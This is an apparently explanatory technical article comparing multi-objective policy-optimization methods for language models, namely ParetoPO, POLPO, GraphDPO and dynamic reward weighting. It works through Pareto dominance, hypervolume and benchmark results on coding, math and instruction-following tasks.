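Non-dominated sorting puts a group's Pareto front in layer 1, the front of the remaining answers in layer 2, and so on until no answers are left. Nothing dominates programs 1 and 2, so they form layer 1, and program 3 is alone in layer 2.

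Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, use these layers to train models that call tools. They sort trajectories, which are complete attempts at a question, including any tool calls. If a group has $N$ layers, a trajectory in layer $\rho$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=N-\rho+1+\beta\,(\hat r_i-0.5),\qquad \hat r_i=\frac{r_i-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} .$$

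Here $r_i$ is a weighted sum of the trajectory's rewards, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest sums in its layer. If all the sums in a layer are equal, $\hat r_i$ is 0.5. The experiments set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the weights can reorder trajectories within a layer but can't move one above a trajectory in a better layer.

With equal weights on the three tests, the advantages are 2.25 for program 1, 1.75 for program 2 and 1.00 for program 3. A dominating answer always gets the higher advantage, as it should. But program 2 also gets a much higher advantage than program 3, although the two are incomparable and each passes one test.

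The order of programs 2 and 3 depends on which other programs the policy samples. Suppose program 1 had passed tests 2 and 3, for a result of (0, 1, 1). It would then dominate program 2 but not program 3, so program 3 would stay in layer 1 and get the higher advantage.

In the tool-use experiments, layering can put a wrong answer above a correct one. One reward is for a correct answer, and the other is

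$$r_{tool}=\exp\big(-0.7\,|n-n^*|\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tool calls and $n^*$ is the lowest number in any successful attempt at the question so far. Consider a hypothetical group in which $n^*$ is 1, with the weights from the paper, 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for tool use:

| Trajectory | Reward vector | Weighted sum | Layer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one call | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
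| Correct, two calls | (1, 0.50) | 0.80 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Wrong, one call | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Correct, three calls | (1, 0.25) | 0.70 | 3 | 1.00 |

The wrong answer gets a higher advantage than the correct answer with three calls, even though the correct one has a clearly higher weighted sum. Giving the tool reward only to correct answers would prevent this, as with the length reward in the GDPO experiments.

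*POCA* (2026) applies a related idea to image generation. Answers that no other answer dominates get positive advantages, clearly poor answers get negative ones, and the rest get zero. To find the poor answers, the method reverses the sign of every reward and sorts again, which selects the answers that dominate nothing. By these definitions, program 2 belongs to both sets, as does any answer that is incomparable with every other answer in its group.

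### ParetoPO's results

ParetoPO trains in two stages and uses the layers only in the second. The first stage runs GRPO on the weighted sum multiplied by a factor that depends on recent growth in the Pareto front's hypervolume. The factor is the same for all trajectories in a training step, so it doesn't change the relative weights. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as it usually does, the factor cancels out.

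The table gives accuracy and the average number of calls to a Python interpreter on five mathematics benchmarks. ToRL-GRPO rewards only correct answers, while the other methods also reward using fewer calls.

| Model and benchmark | ToRL-GRPO | OTC-GRPO | MO-GRPO | ParetoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 77.8%, 2.1 | 74.0%, 1.3 | 71.2%, 2.0 | 80.0%, 0.9 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 2.2 | 20.0%, 1.1 | 16.7%, 1.8 | 30.0%, 0.8 |
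| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 2.3 | 20.0%, 1.1 | 16.7%, 1.8 | 30.0%, 0.8 |
| 1.5B, OlympiadBench | 44.0%, 2.7 | 42.1%, 1.2 | 41.2%, 2.0 | 48.1%, 0.8 |
| 1.5B, AMC23 | 67.5%, 2.5 | 62.5%, 1.1 | 62.5%, 2.1 | 70.0%, 0.8 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 82.2%, 2.2 | 81.0%, 1.5 | 80.8%, 1.9 | 84.6%, 1.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 2.1 | 36.7%, 0.7 | 26.7%, 1.8 | 36.7%, 0.8 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 2.1 | 23.3%, 0.8 | 23.3%, 1.9 | 33.3%, 0.8 |
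| 7B, OlympiadBench | 49.9%, 2.8 | 46.1%, 1.2 | 46.3%, 1.7 | 52.2%, 0.9 |
| 7B, AMC23 | 75.0%, 2.6 | 72.5%, 1.6 | 67.5%, 1.7 | 77.5%, 1.3 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ParetoPO dominates all three methods on these ten measures. With the larger model, it dominates two of them and is incomparable with OTC-GRPO, because OTC-GRPO used 0.1 fewer calls on AIME 2024. On two question-answering datasets where the tool is a search engine, ParetoPO was 3.6 to 8.6 points more accurate than OTC-GRPO, the strongest alternative, and made fewer searches.

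Some of these tests are very small. Each AIME set has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so the smaller model's lead on AMC23 amounts to one problem. The paper marks that lead as statistically significant but reports no spread across training runs.

An ablation tests the layers more directly. When Li and colleagues replaced the layer-based advantages with ordinary GRPO advantages, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.0% on MATH500 and from 48.0% to 46.9% on Natural Questions, and tool use rose slightly. The choice of weights had a larger effect. Putting 80% of the weight on tool use lowered MATH500 accuracy to 71.5%, so a developer who uses the layers still has to choose weights.

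The paper also offers a proof that the second stage converges to a policy that no small change can improve on every reward. The proof relies on a lemma that raising the average advantage in a group never works against a change that improves every reward. A small example contradicts this lemma. Suppose a policy produces (1, 1) with probability $p$ and (0, 0) otherwise, in groups of two. If the two results are equal, they form one layer and the average advantage is 1, and if they differ, they form two layers and the average is 1.5. The expected average is therefore $1+p(1-p)$, which falls as $p$ rises above one half, even though both rewards improve. The update itself uses each trajectory's own advantage and favours (1, 1), so the method can still work, but the proof doesn't explain why.

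### The probability of a partial order

POLPO, short for Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization, avoids ranking program 2 against the others. Yamashita and colleagues give each answer a score based on how much more likely it has become since training began:

$$s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{start}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad w_i=e^{s_i}.$$

The Plackett–Luce model turns these scores into probabilities of complete rankings. It picks the top answer with probability proportional to its weight $w_i$, then picks the next from the answers that remain, and continues to the end. The probability of a ranking $\sigma$ of $n$ answers is

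$$P(\sigma)=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{w_{\sigma_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n}w_{\sigma_j}} .$$

The tests establish only that program 1 is better than program 3. Three of the six possible rankings agree with that:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $\dfrac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3}\cdot\dfrac{w_2}{w_2+w_3}$ |
| 1, 3, 2 | $\dfrac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3}\cdot\dfrac{w_3}{w_2+w_3}$ |
| 2, 1, 3 | $\dfrac{w_2}{w_1+w_2+w_3}\cdot\dfrac{w_1}{w_1+w_3}$ |

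The two rankings that start with program 1 add up to $w_1/(w_1+w_2+w_3)$. Adding the remaining ranking gives

$$\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3}\left(1+\frac{w_2}{w_1+w_3}\right)=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3}\cdot\frac{w_1+w_2+w_3}{w_1+w_3}=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_3}.$$

Program 2's weight cancels out. With weights of 2, 5 and 1, for example, the three rankings have probabilities of about 0.208, 0.042 and 0.417, which add up to 2/3. The total would still be 2/3 if program 2's weight were any other positive number.

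POLPO minimises the negative logarithm of this total. In this example, this loss is the DPO loss for a pair in which program 1 is preferred to program 3. The next table compares the direct push on each program under GRPO, ParetoPO and POLPO. The POLPO values are for equal scores, as at the start of training, and the ParetoPO values have the group mean subtracted to make comparison easier.

| Program | GRPO, reward for passing all tests | GRPO, share of tests passed | ParetoPO | POLPO |
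|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 1, 0) | 0 | +1.41 | +0.58 | +0.50 |
| 2: (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.71 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 3: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

None of the programs passes every test, so a reward for passing all of them gives no signal. Rewarding the share of tests passed makes program 2 less likely, although it is the only program that passes test 3. POLPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of program 2, but that probability can still change because the policy uses the same parameters for all answers.

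### Joint probability and separate pairs

When one answer appears in several comparisons, POLPO's loss is no longer a sum of pairwise losses. Suppose one correct answer dominates two wrong ones that failed in the same way. Every admissible ranking starts with the correct answer, so POLPO's probability is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3},$$

or 1/3 at equal scores. A sum of pairwise DPO losses corresponds to multiplying the two comparison probabilities, $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. That treats the comparisons as independent. But if the correct answer beats one wrong answer, it is more likely to be near the top and therefore to beat the other as well.

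The two losses also push the wrong answers down in different proportions once the scores move apart. If the correct answer has weight 1 and the wrong answers have weights 9 and 1, POLPO pushes the heavier wrong answer down nine times as hard as the lighter one, while the summed pairwise losses push it down only 1.8 times as hard. POLPO therefore concentrates more on the wrong answer most likely to be ranked first.

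GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, introduced, lies between the two. It draws an arrow from each answer to every answer it dominates. Each answer that dominates at least one other then contributes the loss

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{w_i}{w_i+\sum_{j:\,y_i\succ y_j}w_j},$$

and the method averages these losses. For the three programs, only program 1 contributes, and its loss equals POLPO's. In other cases the implied probabilities differ, as these values at equal scores show:

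| Order | Separate pairs | GraphDPO | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer above two tied answers | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two tied answers above one answer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

GraphDPO accounts for the shared winner in the first row but treats the two winners in the second row as independent. Yamashita and colleagues found that the GraphDPO and POLPO losses differed by more than a constant factor in about 80% to 90% of the coding groups that contained dominance.

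GraphDPO's formula can handle any partial order, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on ranked layers. Two programs that pass the same number of tests share a layer, even if they pass different tests. Program 1 would therefore rank above both other programs, just as it does by the share of tests passed. The GraphDPO results below come from Yamashita and colleagues, who applied the GraphDPO loss to the full dominance order.

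### Adding up rankings without listing them

Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, and sixteen have about 21 trillion. POLPO avoids listing them because many rankings share the same remaining answers partway through. Let $H(R)$ be the probability of ranking the set $R$ of remaining answers without violating any known comparison. An answer is eligible to come next if no remaining answer dominates it. Then

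$$H(R)=\sum_{i\ \text{eligible}}\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in R}w_j}\,H(R\setminus\{i\}),\qquad H(\varnothing)=1 .$$

For the three programs, programs 1 and 2 are eligible at the start:

$$H(\{1,2,3\})=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3}H(\{2,3\})+\frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2+w_3}H(\{1,3\}).$$

The order of programs 2 and 3 is free, so $H(\{2,3\})=1$, while $H(\{1,3\})=w_1/(w_1+w_3)$. Substituting these values gives the same total as before.

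The denominator has to include answers that aren't yet eligible. Otherwise, the probabilities of the eligible answers would always sum to one, and there would be nothing to learn. The calculation needs to store only one value for each set of remaining answers, so at most 256 values for a group of eight and 65,536 for a group of sixteen. In the coding experiments, computing this loss instead of GRPO's added less than 0.1% to the time of a training update.

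### Learning FizzBuzz from partial solutions

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on FizzBuzz, a small artificial task. A FizzBuzz program prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and any other number unchanged. The policy filled in three branches of a fixed program by choosing a divisor and an output for each. Each input from 1 to 60 served as a test.

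In the largest version, a random program was correct about once in 2.8 million attempts. Each training run could sample 512,000 programs. The table shows how many of five runs reached a 90% probability of writing a correct program:

| Method | Divisors 3 and 5 | Divisors 3 and 7 | Divisors 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all tests passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, share of tests passed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
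| POLPO's loss, order by share passed | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| POLPO | 5 | 5 | 5 |

POLPO needed about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. Rewarding only fully correct programs failed because the policy rarely, if ever, sampled one to learn from.

The runs with divisors 3 and 11 show how the share of tests passed can mislead. A program that handles multiples of 3 and 11 separately passes every test except input 33, which needs "FizzBuzz". A second program might handle 33 and the multiples of 3 correctly but miss the other multiples of 11. The first program passes 59 tests and the second passes 56, so the pass-rate reward favours the first even though it gets 33 wrong. Neither program dominates the other, so POLPO has no basis for ranking one higher. After 153,600 samples, GRPO with the pass-rate reward passed 98.07% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of getting input 33 right, compared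 with 99.28% for POLPO.

The task suits POLPO because a correct program must combine parts that sampled programs often contain separately. The task also uses a tiny policy instead of a language model.

### Results on coding benchmarks

MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each. Yamashita and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 374 problems, sampling eight answers at a time, and tested them on 500 others. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds. "Solved" is the percentage of problems whose answer passed every test, and "tests" is the average percentage of tests passed.

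| Method | 0.6B, solved | 0.6B, tests | 4B, solved | 4B, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.00 | 34.40 | 62.40 | 66.40 |
| GRPO, all tests passed | 41.47 ± 0.95 | 46.96 ± 1.23 | 66.53 ± 0.31 | 71.49 ± 0.89 |
| GRPO, share of tests passed | 42.47 ± 0.64 | 48.60 ± 0.50 | 66.60 ± 0.53 | 71.18 ± 0.69 |
| GRPO, Pareto advantages | 40.53 ± 0.42 | 46.11 ± 0.60 | 66.20 ± 0.35 | 71.00 ± 0.27 |
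| GDPO | 36.47 ± 1.40 | 41.76 ± 1.99 | 66.60 ± 0.53 | 70.98 ± 0.15 |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 39.73 ± 2.30 | 45.84 ± 2.12 | 66.27 ± 0.76 | 71.07 ± 1.01 |
| GraphDPO | 41.27 ± 1.42 | 47.40 ± 1.03 | 65.87 ± 0.99 | 69.89 ± 1.61 |
| POLPO's loss, order by share passed | 42.00 ± 1.91 | 48.53 ± 1.84 | 67.40 ± 2.11 | 71.93 ± 2.03 |
| POLPO | 44.73 ± 0.61 | 52.42 ± 1.00 | 67.93 ± 0.83 | 75.49 ± 0.56 |

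POLPO dominates every other method here. For the smaller model, it leads GRPO with the pass-rate reward by 2.3 points in problems solved, which is large compared with the spread between seeds. For the larger model, the lead is 1.3 points, or about seven problems, and is less certain.

The other coding results come from one seed per method, so they don't show how much the scores vary between runs. On 1,000 introductory problems from APPS, a harder benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with POLPO solved 25.9%, compared with 24.3% for the best alternative. DPO on dominance pairs solved 21.7% and GraphDPO 21.8%, not much above the starting model's 20.5%.

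The researchers also trained on AceCode, a larger collection of coding problems, and tested on HumanEval and a subset of MBPP. On HumanEval, POLPO tied with GRPO on the original tests and led by three problems out of 164 on a stricter set. On the MBPP subset, it led by seven problems out of 378 on the original tests and by five on the stricter set.

### Which part of POLPO helps

Using dominance alone did not improve on scalar rewards. For the "Pareto advantages" version in the table, Yamashita and colleagues calculated POLPO's pushes at equal scores and used them as advantages in GRPO. This version did slightly worse than GRPO with either scalar reward. They conclude that the gain seems to need both the dominance order and the joint likelihood.

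The experiment doesn't separate the two very well, because the Pareto version of GRPO used learning rates selected for GRPO with scalar rewards. These were $2\times10^{-6}$ for the smaller model and $1\times10^{-6}$ for the larger one, while POLPO used $5\times10^{-6}$ for both.

The joint likelihood may also have changed the pushes little during training. POLPO's $\beta$ was 0.001, so the log-probability of a whole answer would have to change by 100 to move its score by 0.1. The scores therefore probably stayed close together, and the pushes stayed close to those in the Pareto version of GRPO. Besides the learning rate, the main difference is that GRPO divides each answer's push by the answer's length. A fairer test would tune the learning rate for GRPO with Pareto advantages and try that version without dividing by length.

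With scores this close, POLPO and DPO on dominance pairs also differ mainly in how much each group counts. Suppose $m$ of eight answers pass every test and the others all fail in the same way. Both methods then push in the same direction within the group, but POLPO's total push towards the good answers is

$$(8-m)\left(\frac18+\frac17+\cdots+\frac1{9-m}\right).$$

The total push is 0.88 with one good answer, 2.54 with four and 1.72 with seven. The pairwise version used for coding averages over all pairs in a group, so its total push is always 0.5. Some of POLPO's advantage may come from giving more weight to groups with a mix of good and bad answers.

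A better way to isolate the effect of the dominance order is to compare POLPO with the version that orders answers by the share of tests they pass, since both use the same loss, learning rate and other settings. POLPO's solve rate was 2.7 points higher with the smaller model and 0.5 points higher with the larger one, though the other version's results varied by about two points between seeds.

On MBPP the two orders were nearly always the same, because they can differ only when a group contains incomparable answers. At most about 3% of the larger model's training groups did, but POLPO's average test pass rate was still 3.6 points higher. Either those few groups had a surprisingly large influence or part of the gap is chance. APPS and AceCode would be better benchmarks for this comparison, since 14% to 23% of their groups contained incomparable answers, but the researchers didn't run it there.

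### Instruction following

In the instruction-following experiments, programs checked requirements such as format or length. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two datasets, with three seeds and the same learning rate for every method. The table gives the percentage of test prompts where the answer met every requirement.

| Method | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.1 | 57.3 |
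| GRPO, all requirements met | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 88.3 ± 0.2 |
| GRPO, share of requirements met | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |
| GDPO | 56.8 ± 0.3 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| GraphDPO | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 89.7 ± 0.8 |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.7 |

On IFM5, POLPO beat the best scalar reward by 4.2 points, but DPO trained on dominance pairs came within 0.3 points of POLPO. Training on dominance seems to help here, while the joint likelihood seems to add little or nothing. On MulDimIF, POLPO's lead over GraphDPO and GRPO with the pass-rate reward is about as large as the spread between seeds.

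The pairwise method may have done better on IFM5 than in the coding experiments because of how it combined the pairs. According to the paper, the instruction-following runs used "non-normalized variants" of the losses. If this means they summed the pairwise losses instead of averaging them, groups with more comparisons had more influence, as they do in POLPO.

The third task, MathIF, requires a correct answer to a mathematics problem that also follows one to three instructions. It has 420 problems, and the researchers trained with one seed. With the model's reasoning mode on, POLPO met both requirements on 33.8% of problems and DPO on dominance pairs did so on 31.9%, a difference of eight problems. With reasoning off, POLPO reached 21.4% and GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward reached 20.2%. But GRPO solved more of the mathematics problems (31.4% against 26.9%), so neither policy dominates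 the other.

### Groups that provide no comparison

If no answer in a group dominates another, POLPO provides no training signal from that group, even if every answer failed. Yamashita and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, especially when answers pass different and conflicting sets of checks.

In these experiments, conflict was rarely the reason a group had no comparison. In the coding tasks, at most about 1% of groups had answers with different results but none that dominated another. In most groups without a comparison, all the answers had identical results, and neither scalar reward could have distinguished them either.

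The researchers also sampled new groups before and after instruction-following training. A group counts as unsolved here if at least one answer fails a check.

| Dataset | Unsolved groups with a comparison, before | After POLPO | All groups with different results but no dominance, after POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5 | 57.7% | 32.1% | 1.3% |
| MulDimIF | 89.0% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| MathIF, reasoning on | 79.2% | 86.0% | 0.3% |

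After training on IFM5, 56.5% of groups were fully solved and 14.0% provided a comparison. In most of the remaining 29.5%, all sixteen answers failed exactly the same checks. More varied sampling could help in those groups, but a different rule for comparing answers would not.

The loss of signal from restricting comparisons to dominance is clearer on APPS and AceCode. Late in training, POLPO got a signal from a smaller share of unsolved groups than GRPO did with the pass-rate reward, though still well over half. The researchers argue that a smaller share isn't necessarily a drawback, because the extra comparisons that GRPO uses may favour the wrong partial solutions.

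### Noisy scores from AI judges

As with GPDPO, the finely graded scores of AI judges would break many of the ties that make answers comparable. If one answer is clearly better than another on one quality and equally good on two others, noisy judges would score it higher on both of the others only a quarter of the time.

Dominance offers some protection against judges' errors when one answer is better on every quality. Suppose three judges make independent errors and each ranks a pair correctly 84% of the time. All three are right about 60% of the time and all three are wrong about 0.4% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the pair is incomparable. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the real differences are equally large, averaging the three scores ranks the pair correctly about 96% of the time and wrongly about 4%. Dominance makes far fewer wrong comparisons but leaves many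 pairs out. If the judges always make the same errors, perhaps because one model serves as all three judges, dominance is wrong as often as a single judge, 16% of the time.

Wrong comparisons matter because these methods learn from the order within a group. *GRRM* (2026), a study of reward models for machine translation, similarly argues that ranking a worse answer above a better one in GRPO pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

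Training only on the order of answers can still work with a learned reward model. *GOPO* (2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values from 2 for the highest-scoring answer to −2 for the lowest, and claims an improvement over GRPO on tasks that programs can't check. It uses one reward, so it doesn't test dominance. It also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a tiny gap between neighbouring scores counts as much as a large one.

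Ignoring small score differences can break POLPO. Suppose one answer beats another if it is more than 0.5 higher on some score and no more than 0.5 lower on any. Take three answers with scores of (0, 0.4, 0.8), (0.8, 0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8, 0). The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, which forms a cycle. No ranking agrees with all three comparisons, so POLPO's probability is zero and its loss is infinite. Rounding every score to a coarse grade before checking dominance avoids cycles, although two nearly equal scores can still round to different grades. Liu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain comparisons in GraphDPO a weight between 0 and 1, but have not tested this.

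The number of comparable pairs also depends on the number of judges. If two judges ranked 26% of pairs the same way, as the helpfulness and harmlessness models of Lee, Cho and Park did, a group of eight responses would have about seven comparable pairs, enough for POLPO to learn from. With eight independent judges, roughly four in five such groups would have no comparable pairs.

POLPO would learn nothing from those groups. ParetoPO would put all eight answers in one layer, where the weighted sum alone determines their advantages. With many judges, ParetoPO would therefore behave much like the scalarised training it was designed to improve on.

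Of the results described so far, the GD²PO experiment with two learned reward models comes closest to a test with AI judges, although the same models produced both the training and the test scores.

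## Dynamic reward weighting: when one training method dominates another

The experiments on ParetoPO and POLPO compared one trained model per method. Many methods produce a set of models, because developers train once for each choice of reward weights or save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the rewards' influence during training and reports "Pareto dominant solutions" compared with fixed weights. Each run yields a set of checkpoints, so the claim compares sets and could mean several things.

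### Dominance between sets

Suppose one method produces three policies that score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on two rewards, and a rival method produces a single policy that scores (2.5, 2.5). Someone who says that the rival dominates could be making any of three claims:

- For every policy from the first method, the rival has one that dominates it.
- The rival has a policy that dominates at least one of the first method's policies.
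- The rival has a higher summary number, such as an average or a hypervolume.

Below, "set dominance" means the strongest claim, that the rival dominates every policy from the first method. If it held, the rival would be the better choice whatever trade-off a user prefers. Here it fails, because (2.5, 2.5) dominates (2, 2) but is incomparable with the other two policies. A user who weights both rewards equally gets 2.5 from the rival and 2 from the first method, but one who puts 90% of the weight on the first reward gets 2.5 from the rival and 2.8 from the first method's policy at (3, 1).

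Comparing the highest scores on each reward can quickly rule out set dominance. If set B's highest score on any reward exceeds set A's, no policy in A can dominate the policy in B with that score, so A does not dominate B.

Averages over a front can be misleading. Adding (4, 0) and (0, 4) to a set that contains only (3, 3) gives users more choice, but lowers the average from (3, 3) to about (2.33, 2.33). With three rewards, plots that show only two at a time can also mislead. In every such plot, a policy at (2, 2, 2) will look worse than one of the policies at (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3), although none of the three dominates it.

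### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume summarises a set by the volume of score space that its policies cover above a reference point $z$:

$$HV(A;z)=\text{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{a\in A}\{x:\ z_i\le x_i\le a_i\ \text{for every } i\}\Big).$$

With two rewards, each policy covers a rectangle with one corner at $z$ and the opposite corner at the policy's value vector. The hypervolume is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once. If $z = (0, 0)$, the policies at (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) together cover three strips, each one unit wide, with heights 3, 2 and 1, for a total area of 6. A single policy at (2.5, 2.5) covers 6.25, so it has a higher hypervolume than the three together, although it dominates only the one at (2, 2).

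Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking. The three policies now cover an area of $2\times4+3+2=13$, and the single policy covers $3.5^2=12.25$. The two sets tie at (−0.25, −0.25). Lowering the reference point favours sets with extreme policies because it adds more area beneath their highest scores.

If every policy is above the reference point on every reward, a set that dominates another always has a higher hypervolume. When one policy dominates another, its box contains the other's box, so the dominating set covers everything the other set covers. It also covers more, because if every policy in the dominating set lay inside one of the other set's boxes, we could keep moving between the sets and finding better policies forever, which is impossible with finitely many policies. A higher hypervolume doesn't imply set dominance, as the single policy's 6.25 shows. But if moving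 the reference point reverses the ranking, neither set dominates the other.

A developer who wants Pareto improvements can use the baseline's value vector as the reference point and exclude policies that score below it on any reward. With a baseline at (1.5, 1.5), only (2, 2) from the first set counts, and it covers an area of 0.25, while (2.5, 2.5) covers 1. Subtracting the baseline's scores also removes the arbitrary constants in reward-model scores.

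This choice ignores some real improvements. In the earlier comparison of four policies, policy A dominated the baseline but tied with it on harmlessness, so its box has no thickness in that direction and its hypervolume is zero. Policy C improved all three scores, so its hypervolume is $0.05\times0.10\times0.10=0.0005$. A positive hypervolume above the baseline proves that the set contains a Pareto improvement, but a hypervolume of zero doesn't rule one out.

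### Two ways to adjust the rewards

Lu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Programs computed all three rewards, without an AI judge. An answer earned the accuracy reward if it matched the reference and the clarity reward if it contained explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". The conciseness reward compared the answer's length with the average length of earlier answers.

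The first method, hypervolume-guided weighting, starts from weights that the user chooses. After each training step, it tests the new checkpoint on validation problems and calculates $\Delta HV$, the hypervolume that the checkpoint adds to the front found so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta HV).$$

The factor is 0.5 when the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 for very large additions. An addition of 0.1 gives about 0.65.

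This method gives every answer in a step the same factor, so despite its name, it never changes one reward's weight relative to another's. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the factor cancels out, as in ParetoPO's first stage. Without that division, the factor scales the whole update, much as a change in the learning rate would.

Gradient-based weighting does change the relative weights, and it doesn't need the user to choose them. Let $\nabla J_i$ be the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve objective $i$ fastest. The method calculates each objective's influence, updates its weight and rescales the weights to sum to one:

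$$I_i=\Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k\Big\rangle,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. For the GRPO runs, $\eta/\mu$ was initially 0.1. An objective has a large influence if its own gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others.

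Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (−1, 1) for conciseness. They sum to (2, 2), so the influences are 6, 2 and 0. One update from equal weights gives about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Conciseness loses weight because it conflicts with the other two objectives.

The rule follows from the approximation that a small training step changes the unweighted sum of the objectives by an amount proportional to $\sum_i w_iI_i$. The method therefore shifts weight to the objectives that raise the unweighted sum fastest, even if an individual objective gets worse.

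### What Lu and colleagues found

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Math500, which has 500 problems divided into training, validation and test sets. The baselines used three fixed weightings. The accuracy-focused weighting gave half the weight to accuracy, the balanced one weighted the rewards equally, and the efficiency-focused one gave 37.5% each to conciseness and clarity. The researchers trained with GRPO and two simpler policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and RLOO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

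Each cell below gives accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front. The last column compares the hypervolume-guided averages with those for fixed weights.

| Method and weights | Fixed weights | Hypervolume-guided | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy | 0.832, 701, 0.962 | 0.850, 619, 0.970 | Dominates |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832, 687, 0.935 | 0.825, 683, 0.955 | Incomparable |
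| GRPO, efficiency | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.840, 731, 0.967 | Incomparable |
| REINFORCE, accuracy | 0.789, 837, 0.977 | 0.805, 827, 0.988 | Dominates |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798, 872, 0.994 | 0.788, 837, 0.978 | Incomparable |
| REINFORCE, efficiency | 0.778, 676, 0.985 | 0.790, 618, 1.000 | Dominates |
| RLOO, accuracy | 0.827, 677, 0.965 | 0.829, 813, 0.940 | Incomparable |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820, 720, 0.940 | 0.823, 639, 0.955 | Dominates |
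| RLOO, efficiency | 0.830, 565, 0.967 | 0.843, 700, 0.980 | Incomparable |

The hypervolume-guided average dominates in four of nine comparisons and is incomparable in the other five. The differences in the GRPO rows may be mostly due to chance. If the factor cancels out, both columns come from nearly the same training procedure, yet they differ by up to 1.8 percentage points in accuracy and 82 tokens in length.

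The gradient-based method looks stronger. It starts from equal weights, so there is only one version for each training algorithm. The table gives its averages and their differences from the averages for each fixed weighting. A negative length difference means shorter answers.

| Method | Gradient-based | Against accuracy-focused | Against balanced | Against efficiency-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
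| GRPO | 0.836, 650, 0.980 | 0, −181, +0.032 | +0.006, −211, +0.020 | +0.001, −192, +0.030 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802, 1202, 0.868 | +0.038, −173, +0.038 | +0.042, −134, +0.018 | +0.047, −159, +0.043 |
| RLOO | 0.820, 701, 0.980 | +0.005, −399, +0.075 | 0, −146, +0.043 | −0.010, −123, +0.040 |

The gradient-based method's averages dominate eight of the nine baselines. The exception is RLOO with efficiency-focused weights, which is more accurate. But these baselines are mostly weaker than the fixed-weight runs in the previous table. Balanced REINFORCE, for example, averaged 1,336 tokens in these runs and 872 in the earlier ones. A change in training settings probably explains the difference, since the gradient-based experiments used a falling learning rate and the earlier ones used a constant rate. The gradient-based method dominates only three of the nine fixed-weight averages in the earlier table.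 A developer choosing a method would want to know how it compares with the best available fixed-weight run, whichever settings produced it.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that better averages don't guarantee better fronts, and refer readers to plots of the checkpoints. According to the paper, these plots show the gradient-based method's fronts dominating every baseline with GRPO and REINFORCE. Lu and colleagues also ran both dynamic methods and the baselines at the same constant learning rate, once on algebra problems from a larger dataset and once with an older DeepSeek model. They report better trade-offs from both dynamic methods, with the gradient-based one ahead, but show these results only as plots.

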